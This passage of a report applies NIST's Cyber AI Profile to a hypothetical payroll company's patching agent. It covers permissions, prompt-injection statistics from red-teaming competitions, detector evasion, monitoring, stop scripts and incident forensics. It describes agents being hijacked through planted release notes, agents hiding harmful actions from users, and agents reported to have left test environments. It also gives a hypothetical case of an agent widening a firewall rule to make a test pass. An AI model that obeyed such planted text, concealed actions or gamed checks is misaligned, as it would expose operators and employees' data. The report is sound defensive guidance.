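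PR.PS-05 is more concrete. According to its Secure cell, organisations sometimes let agents run any code, but in most applications they should limit this ability, confine it to a sandbox (an isolated environment), require approval and monitoring, or forbid it completely. The general column has a stricter rule against automatically downloading or running code from any system. Taken literally, that would rule out the payroll company's agent, because patching means downloading and running code.

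The same cell suggests a way round the problem, because it also tells organisations to scan all software and check its source. The company sets up an internal store of patches. Ordinary software fetches each patch from its maker, verifies the maker's digital signature, scans the file and puts it in the store, and the agent can install only what is there. The agent also gets a short list of permitted commands instead of a full command line. The company ends up with these rules:

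| Action | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|
| Read notices, logs and version numbers | Allowed |
| Install a patch from the store on a test server | Allowed |
| Install a patch on a live server after it has passed on a test server | Allowed, except on pay-run servers just before payday |
| Change a firewall rule or open a server to the internet | Allowed after an engineer approves |
| Install software from anywhere else | Forbidden |
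| Create accounts, widen its own permissions, or delete logs or backups | Forbidden |

The company could instead have an engineer approve every change. If the agent makes 150 changes a week and a proper check takes four minutes, the checks would take ten hours a week, a good part of the time the agent was meant to save. Checking only the 15 riskiest changes would take an hour, but a change that somebody wrongly classed as routine would take effect without approval. The draft permits either arrangement, since the Defend cell for PR.IR-01 recommends human approval or automatic policy checks for network changes that AI initiates but doesn't specify when to use each.

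The company requires an engineer's approval only for risky changes, and ordinary code outside the model sorts the risky changes from the routine ones. If the agent did the sorting, a prompt injection could make it label a dangerous change as routine. The company can tell from the timestamps if it requires too many approvals, because an engineer who approves forty changes in three minutes isn't reading them. An outage traced to a change on the routine list is a sign that it requires too few.

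Permissions also tend to grow. When a narrow rule blocks a legitimate patch, the quickest fix is to give the agent full access as a temporary measure. Under Defend, PR.AA-05 recommends reviewing agents' privileges periodically, as for other privileged accounts. Comparing an agent's permissions with what it has done in the past three months will reveal most of the excess. A long list of legitimate requests that were refused indicates that the permissions are too narrow.

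### How often prompt injection works

These preparations take much more effort than installing a filter that looks for malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Whether the filter could replace them depends on how often attackers can hijack an agent, which means using prompt injection to make it act for them. Megas and colleagues note under ID.RA-02 that new hijacking techniques are more likely to appear in AI research than in the usual sources of security news.

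*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early study published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Across five malicious tasks, repeating the attacks raised average success from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. One of the five, downloading and running a malicious script, had a high success rate and would be disastrous for a patching agent. The model is long out of date, but later studies have also found that testing only with known attacks makes agents look much safer than they are.

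The largest set of attempted attacks comes from a public competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents using 22 models. Instructions planted in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to it. When the goal was a forbidden action, planted instructions succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. A session could include several attempts, and only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded.

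A second competition is closer to the payroll company's situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models. In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the target was a coding agent that ran commands and changed files. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user a final answer that hid it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 2.51% in the coding scenarios.

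These attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an open firewall harms the payroll company whether or not the agent mentions it, and the rates are higher without the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro then took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

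Even a 0.5% attack success rate is high for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts. But the risk varies greatly by task. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Models that anyone can download were generally easier to hijack, which counts against running one in-house. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's account of the same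 competition, recommends such comparisons to organisations choosing a model. The payroll company can ask for them in its checks under GV.SC-06.

Newer models resist injection better, but persistent attackers still succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with an attacker that revised the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The table gives attack success rates for five of the agents. Its last column covers only attacks meant to change something in an application, not those meant to make the agent give a false answer.

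| Model | Fixed injection | Revised attacks | Revised attacks to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |

The last column is the relevant one for a patching agent, and the best model did far better there than the worst. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against fixed injections but was more than three times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to revised attacks on application settings, so a buyer who saw only the first column would choose the wrong model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used AI attackers against newer models. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget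 tested.

### Whether a filter can replace limits on permissions

Filters stop some attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send messages for them, and detectors blocked many attempts that had otherwise succeeded. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Its filter, a language model, kept the attack success rate below 1% against injections that people had written to deceive it. But the testers chose each injection at random from a prepared list, so no attacker learned from a failure. In a harder test in the same paper, an AI model kept improving its attacks, and three other defences failed 94% to 99% of the time.

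Detectors generally do badly against attackers who can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated attacker with access to detectors' verdicts and confidence scores evaded three well-known detectors more than 90% of the time. Human attackers found 123 successful injections against even the strictest setting. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block much more harmless text. This is a particular problem for a patching agent, because genuine security notices are full of urgent instructions to run commands as an administrator. If the payroll company relied on a strict filter, the filter would hold back real notices, patches would arrive late, and the company's engineers would soon make the filter less strict.

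Limits outside the model have done better in the few tests so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, software that checks an agent's actions against a policy before they go ahead. With Progent, average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better. This evidence is thin, because the test used one hand-written type of adaptive attack, three runs and a relatively weak model. A stronger reason to expect such limits to hold is that, unlike a filter, they don't have to recognise every malicious text. An agent whose key can't create accounts won't create one, whatever it has read.

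So a filter can't replace limits on permissions, but those limits can't stop every attack either, as the second competition shows. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, such as a coding agent adding a hidden flaw while fixing a bug. The payroll company's agent has to install patches and edit settings, and a planted instruction could have it skip a vital patch or request a firewall change that sounds reasonable. Least privilege doesn't prevent this. The approvals and the patch store prevent some of these attacks, and a filter reduces how often they succeed. The company also buys a filter, but sets the agent's permissions as if it had none.

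### Protecting what the agent reads, produces and learns from

The rows on data were written mainly with training in mind. PR.DS-01, on stored data, has a 1 under Secure, but it recommends the same encryption and backups as for other software. ID.AM-07 is more specific to AI. It recommends that organisations track where training data came from and how they altered it, because an unexplained modification may mean that an attacker has poisoned the data (corrupted it to change how the model behaves).

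The payroll company doesn't train a model, so most of this falls to its supplier. It could have the supplier fine-tune the model on five years of the company's maintenance records, which might help the agent follow local habits. But under the general column of PR.DS-10, a model is as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while working. The maintenance records contain employees' names and bank details that engineers pasted in while solving problems, so the company would have to guard the fine-tuned model as carefully as the payroll itself. Instead, it puts a few examples in the agent's instructions, with personal details removed. If it had fine-tuned the model, a false employee record planted in the training data could have revealed a leak by appearing later in the agent's output.

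The profile's entry for PR.DS-10, which has priority 1 under Secure, contrasts conventional database queries with AI search. A conventional query returns exactly the fields it names, while an AI search returns whatever seems related in meaning, which is harder to control. The company therefore gives its agent a handful of fixed queries about servers and patches, and no search across company documents. As a result, the agent will occasionally lack useful background.

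For output, the Defend cell recommends removing sensitive data from prompts and filtering responses. The evidence for filtering is stronger here. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Checking each response with ordinary code before it reached the user prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the secrets in the test were planted in advance, and code can recognise a known password more easily than a stray salary figure. The company uses such a check to block keys and bank account numbers in the agent's messages, and does not give the agent access to other payroll data.

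### What staff must learn

Under PR.AT-01, which has priority 1 for Secure, all staff should know about the limits of models, adversarial input such as prompt injection, and concept drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those a model learned. Under PR.AT-02, which has priority 2, the people who protect AI systems should understand both cybersecurity and AI. GV.RR-04 repeats GV.OC-04's advice on explaining a system's mistakes to users, and recommends building such knowledge into hiring and training. Megas and colleagues specify the topics and recommend frequent updates, but they don't say how much training is enough or how to tell whether it worked.

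The company chooses a short briefing for all 250 staff and a half-day of practice, twice a year, for the engineers who approve the agent's changes. A long annual course for everyone would take hundreds of working hours, and most staff never see the agent. Because the agent reads maintenance tickets, the briefing includes a rule that staff should mark any text from outsiders that they paste into a ticket.

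The engineers need to practise reading the change itself. In the second hijacking competition, attackers regularly got an agent to do harm and then report that all was well, so an engineer who relies on the agent's summary can approve an attack. The company tests the engineers by occasionally submitting a harmless but wrong firewall change with a convincing explanation, and anyone who approves it needs more than the half-day of practice.

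## Monitoring a running agent, stopping it and recovering

Once its agent is running, the payroll company has to notice when the agent does something wrong, stop it and repair the damage. The Detect, Respond and Recover tables cover this in 32 rows. In the Secure column, 19 of these rows contain only the stock phrase, including those on declaring an incident and notifying outsiders. The company therefore reads the general and Defend columns, as it did when it set the agent's permissions.

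### What to log

PR.PS-04, on log records, has a priority of 1 under Secure. Megas and colleagues recommend logging parameters that ordinary software doesn't have, such as detection thresholds and the model's settings while it runs. Under Defend, they add the request, the response and whether the response complied with policy, and suggest protecting logs from tampering. The general advice in DE.CM-06, on outside suppliers, is to log requests, responses, metadata and relevant metrics.

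The company turns this into one record for each action the agent takes:

- the job, and who requested it
- the full text the model received, including release notes and extracts from website logs
- the model's version and settings
- the command, the key the agent used and the result
- whether the command went through, failed or waited for approval, and who approved it

The company stores the text, not just a link, because a software maker or an attacker can edit a web page later. The agent's account can add records but can't change or delete them. Full text takes far more space than a list of commands and may contain personal data from the website's logs, so the company deletes it after 90 days unless an investigation needs it. Deleting it sooner would reduce the privacy risk, but even with the 90-day limit, the text would be gone by the time a team discovered an attack four months late.

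The Cyber AI Profile gives DE.CM-01 priority 2 under Secure and recommends monitoring AI traffic separately from other traffic, so that investigators can easily tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. This takes the company little extra work, because the agent already has its own account.

### What counts as unusual behaviour

DE.CM-09 covers the monitoring of hardware, software and data, and has a priority of 1 under Secure. Megas and colleagues reason that organisations need new ways to track AI's actions because it can write and run its own code. They also say organisations may monitor a model's inputs and outputs for attacks or anomalies. They don't define an anomaly, but the Defend cell gives examples: unexpected file writes, unexpected calls to other software and newly generated programs.

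The company could buy a tool that learns the agent's normal week and flags departures from it. Such a tool can catch things nobody foresaw, but patching is irregular, and an urgent patch for 200 servers would look like an attack. The company starts with fixed rules in ordinary code, which miss whatever the engineers didn't think of but produce fewer false alarms. The code raises an alarm if:

- the agent changes a server or setting that its current job doesn't name
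- the live firewall differs from the list of approved rules
- the agent contacts an address that isn't in the inventory
- the company's controls refuse more than five of its commands in an hour

The last rule covers what NIST, NSA and CISA call a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Near-misses are worth recording because they can reveal a weak control before it fails.

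A second AI model could read all the logs more cheaply than a person, but it would also read any instructions an attacker had planted in them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that the largest developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests, because of the volume of data. In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA caution against relying on AI alone. The payroll company's agent produces far fewer records, so an engineer can read ten of them in full every Friday. To check the alarms, another engineer occasionally uses the agent's account to make a harmless change that isn't part of any job, and times how long the alarm takes to go off.

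### Who may stop the agent, and how

The Secure cell for RS.MI-01, on containing incidents, has the stock phrase and a rating of 2. The reason given for the rating is that incidents started by AI can move faster than people, but the methods of containing them stay the same. The Defend cell has a step specific to agents, quickly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges and returning it to a trusted state.

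At the payroll company, the engineer on call can stop the agent, but only the head of infrastructure may restart it, because a mistaken restart could expose people's pay records. Stopping the agent by mistake usually just delays a night's patches.

Stopping an agent takes more than one step. If the company disables the agent's account, the agent can't get new keys, but a key issued at 1:50 may still work until 2:50 unless somebody revokes it. Switching off the agent's machine stops the agent at once but erases the machine's memory, which may hold evidence. The engineers therefore write a script that revokes the current key, disables the account, cuts the machine's network connections and pauses the machine with its memory intact. The script runs automatically if the agent creates an account or deletes a log, and the engineer decides whether to run it for other alarms.

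Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment before any incident. The tree should cover what a team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the payroll company, the main complication is a patch the agent has half installed. An engineer has to finish or remove it by hand, so the script also prints a list of unfinished jobs.

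Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations could shut down whole systems if they can't tell how far an incident involving an agent has spread. It argues that existing frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61 don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour nobody can control. The current version of SP 800-61 is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). Japan AISI's criticism also applies to the Profile's stock phrase, which presents an organisation's existing programme as sufficient.

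### An incident hour by hour

At 1:40 one morning, the agent starts installing a patch on a server that produces payroll reports. Twelve minutes later it edits a firewall rule so that any computer on the internet can reach the server, not just those in the company's offices. Nobody asked for this change, and it should have required an engineer's approval. But the code that flags risky changes checks only for commands that create or delete a firewall rule, and the agent used a command that edits an existing one.

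| Time | What happens | Subcategory (Secure rating) | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:52 | The log records the command, the job and the key | PR.PS-04 (1) | Nobody could show that the agent made the change |
| 1:55 | A script finds that the firewall differs from the approved list and wakes the engineer on call | DE.CM-09 (1) | The server might stay open for weeks |
| 2:03 | The engineer stops the agent, copies the altered rule and restores the old one | RS.MI-01 (2) | The agent could open the server again |
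| 2:20 | The engineer checks the written criteria, declares an incident and calls the head of infrastructure | DE.AE-08 (3), RS.MA-02 (2), RS.MA-04 (3) | The engineer might treat it as a glitch and go back to bed |
| 3:00 | The team copies what the agent read and did, asks the supplier to keep its records and logs its own steps | RS.AN-07 (1), RS.MA-01 (2), RS.AN-06 (3) | Routine deletion could destroy evidence |
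| 5:00 | The team looks for outside connections during the 11 minutes the rule was open | DE.AE-04 (3), RS.AN-08 (3) | The company wouldn't know whose data was at risk |
| 8:00 | The team classifies the incident and investigates the cause | RS.MA-03 (2), DE.AE-02 (2), RS.AN-03 (1) | The team might fix the wrong thing |
| 11:00 | A lawyer works out whom the company has to notify | RS.CO-02 (3) | The company could miss a legal deadline |
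| 15:00 | Engineers check everything else the agent changed that night | RC.RP-01 (2), RC.RP-05 (3) | A second harmful change could remain |

The Secure cell for DE.AE-08, on declaring incidents, contains only the stock phrase, and the step at 2:20 shows a weakness of it. A company's existing criteria probably depend on whether somebody gained access without permission. This agent used a valid key and a permitted command, so under those criteria there was no incident. The company needs an extra criterion, such as any change to security settings that no job requested. The Secure cells for RS.MA-02 and RS.MA-03 do recommend new criteria and categories for AI incidents, but these are for validating and sorting reports, after somebody has already reported the event.

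At 3:00 the team also calculates a digital fingerprint of each file it copies, so it can later show that nobody has altered the copies. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether a team could prove its evidence was intact or could only say it had found no sign of tampering.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

By 8:00 the team has two possible explanations. The cause may have been a prompt injection, with an instruction planted in the patch's release notes to open the server so that the software maker could "verify" the installation. Or it may have been a malfunction, in which the agent tested the server after patching it, found that the test timed out, and widened the rule to make the test pass.

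An attack and a malfunction would leave the same command, key and altered rule in the log. The team can tell them apart only if it kept the full text that the model received before it issued the command.

A company that read only the Secure column could easily make this omission. The column's example for PR.PS-04 is the model's settings. Its cell for RS.AN-07, on preserving incident data, covers which dataset the developer used for training, when, and with what parameters. The general column for RS.AN-07 does mention inputs, and the Defend cell recommends preserving "logs, inputs, outputs, and decision chains". That recommendation belongs in the Secure cell too, because these records matter as much for an agent that patches servers as for one that hunts intruders.

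Asking the model why it opened the server is unreliable, because it will produce a plausible answer whether or not the answer is true. The team can learn more by repeating the job on spare servers. Suppose the team runs the job 20 times with the original release notes and 20 times with the suspicious sentence removed. If the agent opens the server 12 times in the first set and never in the second, the sentence is almost certainly the cause. A single repeat would prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The test also requires the same model version and settings, which is one reason to log them.

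The team's next steps depend on whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction. After an attack, the team has to block the source, look for other servers whose patches came with the same notes, and warn the software maker. After a malfunction, it has to change the agent's instructions and tell the model's supplier. In both cases, it has to fix the code that allowed the edit.

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents in a similar way. It lists poisoned data and backdoors as intentional, and unauthorised decisions, drifting data and user error as unintentional. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, the release notes might give customers honest but careless advice to make the server reachable from the internet. This would be a control incident under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, because neither the operator nor an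 adversary directed the agent to act.

The three agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which information or a computer system is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

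### Restoring systems and restarting the agent

Recovery doesn't always require retraining a model. In the general column of RC.RP-01, Megas and colleagues also list simpler steps, such as restoring data, updating software, changing passwords or going back to an older version of the system. The payroll company needs only steps like these, but it still has three things to restore.

Engineers use the log to list every setting and file the agent has changed since its last verified job, then compare each with a saved copy. Restoring only the firewall rule would leave any other changes in place.

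PR.DS-11, which has a 2 under Secure, recommends protected, tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. If the agent keeps notes between jobs, the team has to check those too, because a planted instruction could survive there and take effect after the restart. A backup from the previous night could contain the same instruction. According to the Secure cell for RC.RP-03, a model's data may have caused the incident, and the general column recommends regular tests of backups and earlier models.

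The supplier runs the model, so the company can only ask for another version. Going back to an older version may not help. Under PR.IR-03, Megas and colleagues point out that earlier models may share a newly discovered weakness and that building a resistant model may be difficult. The company therefore keeps its current version and tightens the model's permissions.

For RC.RP-05, on confirming normal operation, the Secure cell has a 3 and the stock phrase. The Defend cell recommends checking restored models and data for leftover corruption and confirming that the system performs as expected. The company adopts this advice and writes its own conditions for restarting the agent:

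- the approval code now stops every command that can alter a firewall rule, and an engineer has tried each one
- the agent has new keys and a clean copy of its instructions
- the job that went wrong now succeeds 20 times in a row on spare servers
- the head of infrastructure has read the findings and signed them

For the first week, an engineer approves every change. If the team never finds the cause, the company can still restart the agent without access to the firewall. Keeping the agent off indefinitely would also be risky, because unpatched servers would accumulate faster than two engineers could patch them.

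### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and presented it as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

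The proof assumes a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. A "checker" stands for the safeguards, including filters, approval steps and monitoring. It confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The first version of the theorem also assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The argument then runs as follows:

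1. Choose a large number, n, and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
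4. This program is short. It needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, storing it takes only 20 bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have output it, and the confirmed statement would be false. The checker confirms only true statements, so the search never outputs anything.

It follows that the checker can't confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

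This argument establishes a limit on proving how long a program must be to output a given prompt. Immediately after the theorem, Vassilev concludes that a forbidden prompt will get past the checker, but the argument does not establish that. For example, a one-line program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "firewall", yet the theorem applies to this policy too, since infinitely many prompts contain the word. Step 3 also assumes that the search program can pick out the forbidden prompts, which is what a perfect filter does.

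Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is finite, so a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect checker, though far too large to build. The proof uses the same statement about program length and has the same gap.

NIST's claim that some prompt will always defeat an AI system's guardrails may well be true in practice, but this proof doesn't show it. Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive, that people can hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters, and a filter that relies on interpreting language will misjudge some of these. The hijacking tests are even better evidence, because attackers who revised their attempts beat fixed filters.

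The proof also isn't a reason to prefer continuous monitoring. Vassilev includes monitoring among the safeguards the theorem covers, and every update produces another finite set of rules. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem that a system that keeps changing can pass a limited check at every stage while persistently violating the safety property. That result concerns systems that can modify themselves without restriction, which the payroll company's agent can't do, but ten clean records on a Friday still don't prove that the agent is safe.

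Some impossibility results are easy to work around. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about gatekeepers for AI agents, and its title describes a limit on approving safe programs. A company can work within that limit by refusing whatever its rules don't cover, though it loses some useful work. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and concluded that some rule out complete guarantees of security, while others are of limited use because they are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

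NIST's practical advice is sound for other reasons. It recommends red teams (testers who attack the system to find its weaknesses), continuous updates to the guardrails, and operational resilience, which means limiting the harm from a successful attack and recovering quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A company with 250 staff can't keep a red team busy all year, but it can install its filter's updates and repeat a set of known attacks every month. It should put most of its effort into resilience, which here means tight permissions and a tested stop script.

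### The ten practices of October 2026

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover agents in more detail than the Profile does. Johnson reports that the practices followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that their agents had left test environments. The table lists the practices beside the parts of the CSF that cover similar topics.

| Stage | Practices | Related parts of the CSF |
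|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Incident analysis (RS.AN) and mitigation (RS.MI) |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Recovery plan (RC.RP) |
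| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Communication during response (RS.CO) and recovery (RC.CO) |

The three agencies attach CSF codes to many of their detailed recommendations, so an organisation can add the recommendations to the rows it already uses. For example, RS.MI-01 appears beside the advice to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. RS.MA-03 appears beside the advice to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. These would have helped the engineer at 2:20. The agencies also recommend a written control policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically.

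The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document says only that they "may also apply to deployers", but in its press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them.

The payroll company can do much of the preparation without a research laboratory. It already limits the agent's access, and it can state the scope of each job in the agent's instructions, send the agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway with a list of permitted addresses, and hold drills. The most useful recommendation may be to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The company's engineers had instead assumed that the agent would change firewall rules only with the commands they had thought of.

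Other recommendations fit less well. The agencies advise paying particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights, but here the supplier holds the weights. Single-use infrastructure, or machines deleted after one task, works for tests but not for the live servers the agent has to patch. Deleting machines could also destroy evidence unless the company copies the logs first. The company could test its controls with AI attackers on spare servers, but the agencies recommend this only where an attacker that exceeds its task couldn't harm critical systems. Independent auditors would probably cost more than this agent saves.

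Johnson also reports that the guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This makes sense for a developer whose pause could delay a product by months. At the payroll company, waiting for an executive at 2 a.m. would only have kept the server open longer, so the company applies this advice only to restarts.

A drill takes fewer resources. In-Q-Tel describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. The payroll company could base a drill on its own firewall incident and withhold the text the agent read, to show the team how little they can conclude without that text.

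### Whether the practices neglect those who are harmed

An agent can harm people who never agreed to use it. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article of 3 December, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes is a co-founder of Mitiga, which helps organisations respond to security incidents in cloud services.

Some of the guidance concerns victims. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, and the readiness advice includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents and send information. The channel matters because a victim may notice an intrusion before the agent's operator does. Practices 9 and 10, which cover notifying government and informing the public, could also help victims who don't yet know that an agent has reached their systems.

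The objection is stronger on two other points. The practices are voluntary, so they give a victim no right to logs, help or compensation if the operator stays silent. They also address the organisation that runs the agent, but a company needs its own plan for when someone else's agent enters its server. The SANS checklist includes checking whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

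The criticism applies more strongly to the Profile. Under Secure, both RS.CO-02, on notifying people of incidents, and RS.CO-03, on sharing information, are rated 3 and contain only the stock phrase. The Defend cell for RS.CO-02 mentions internal teams and external suppliers but not outsiders whom an agent has harmed. The fullest reference to notification under Secure is in RS.MA-01, where Megas and colleagues note that leaks of personal data may trigger legal duties to notify. In the payroll company's case, those duties would protect the people whose pay records were on the server, but would do less for a business whose website the agent had knocked offline without leaking anything.

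### What NIST's May 2026 workshop found

NIST has acknowledged that its guidance on AI incidents needs more work. On 14 May 2026, it brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and in November it published their views as NIST IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and identifies gaps in how organisations prepare and respond.

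NIST's areas for future work include updating SP 800-61, the guide that Japan AISI considers inadequate for AI, and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. An updated guide could specify which of an agent's inputs an organisation should keep, and for how long.

The report also points to a need to clarify who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. At 3:00 on the night of its incident, the payroll company had to ask its supplier to preserve records that only the supplier held. The supplier had promised to do so because the company had asked it to before signing. A company that had accepted the standard terms might have had no right to those records.

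## Turning outcomes into controls and checking that they are met

Suppose a customer sends the payroll company a questionnaire asking whether the company manages its agent's access in line with the Cyber AI Profile. The company could truthfully answer yes, but so could a competitor whose agent uses an administrator's password from a shared spreadsheet, because someone manages the spreadsheet. The customer learns something only if the company can name requirements that its agent could have failed and show that the agent met them.

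### From an outcome to a control

The outcome PR.AA-01 is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. It doesn't specify a method or a threshold, so two competent assessors could examine the same account and disagree about whether the outcome has been achieved. A control is narrower because it specifies a safeguard and what the safeguard applies to, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. In AU-11, for example, the organisation fills in how long it will keep log records. Almost any organisation could meet a requirement just to keep logs, but a requirement to keep an agent's logs for 90 days isn't met if a record from 80 days ago is missing.

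AU-11 comes from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the SP 800-53 catalogue. The catalogue covers both how strong a safeguard is and how much confidence people can have in it. For example, a strict access policy may describe a strong safeguard, but people can have little confidence in it until somebody has tried to get round it.

The Profile's references to SP 800-53 help an organisation find possible controls. A sample row in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) lists 14 for PR.AA-01. One of them, IA-06, covers hiding a password on the screen while a person types it, which is irrelevant to an agent. The list doesn't show which controls matter most for an agent or how to set the values that the controls leave to the organisation.

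SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements (optional additions to a control). NIST therefore publishes three baselines, ready-made selections for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline for one kind of system or situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as the result, a "fully-specified" set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance.

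For the patching agent, the adjustments might look like this:

| Adjustment | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | IA-09: software proves its identity before it communicates | The agent has to authenticate to every server. No baseline includes this control |
| Remove | IA-06: hide passwords during typing | The agent doesn't type passwords |
| Fill in a blank | AC-06(07): review privileges at a chosen interval | Engineers review the agent's permissions every three months |
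| Explain | AU-03: what a log record contains | The source of an event includes the text the model read |

An organisation could make these decisions itself, but each requires some knowledge of both agents and the catalogue. A published overlay would save that work and let a customer compare two suppliers against the same list.

### The overlays NIST is writing

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its project to write such overlays for AI from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on super intelligence. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. For developers, NIST (2025) proposes matching the controls to its existing guidance on secure software and on preventing misuse of models.

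NIST has not published an overlay for agents. The page offers only an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The outline, which NIST (2026) released for discussion at the January workshop on the Profile, lists five planned volumes, beginning with a methodology (NIST IR 8605) and the predictive overlay (8605A). The last volume, 8605D, will cover both single and multiple agents.

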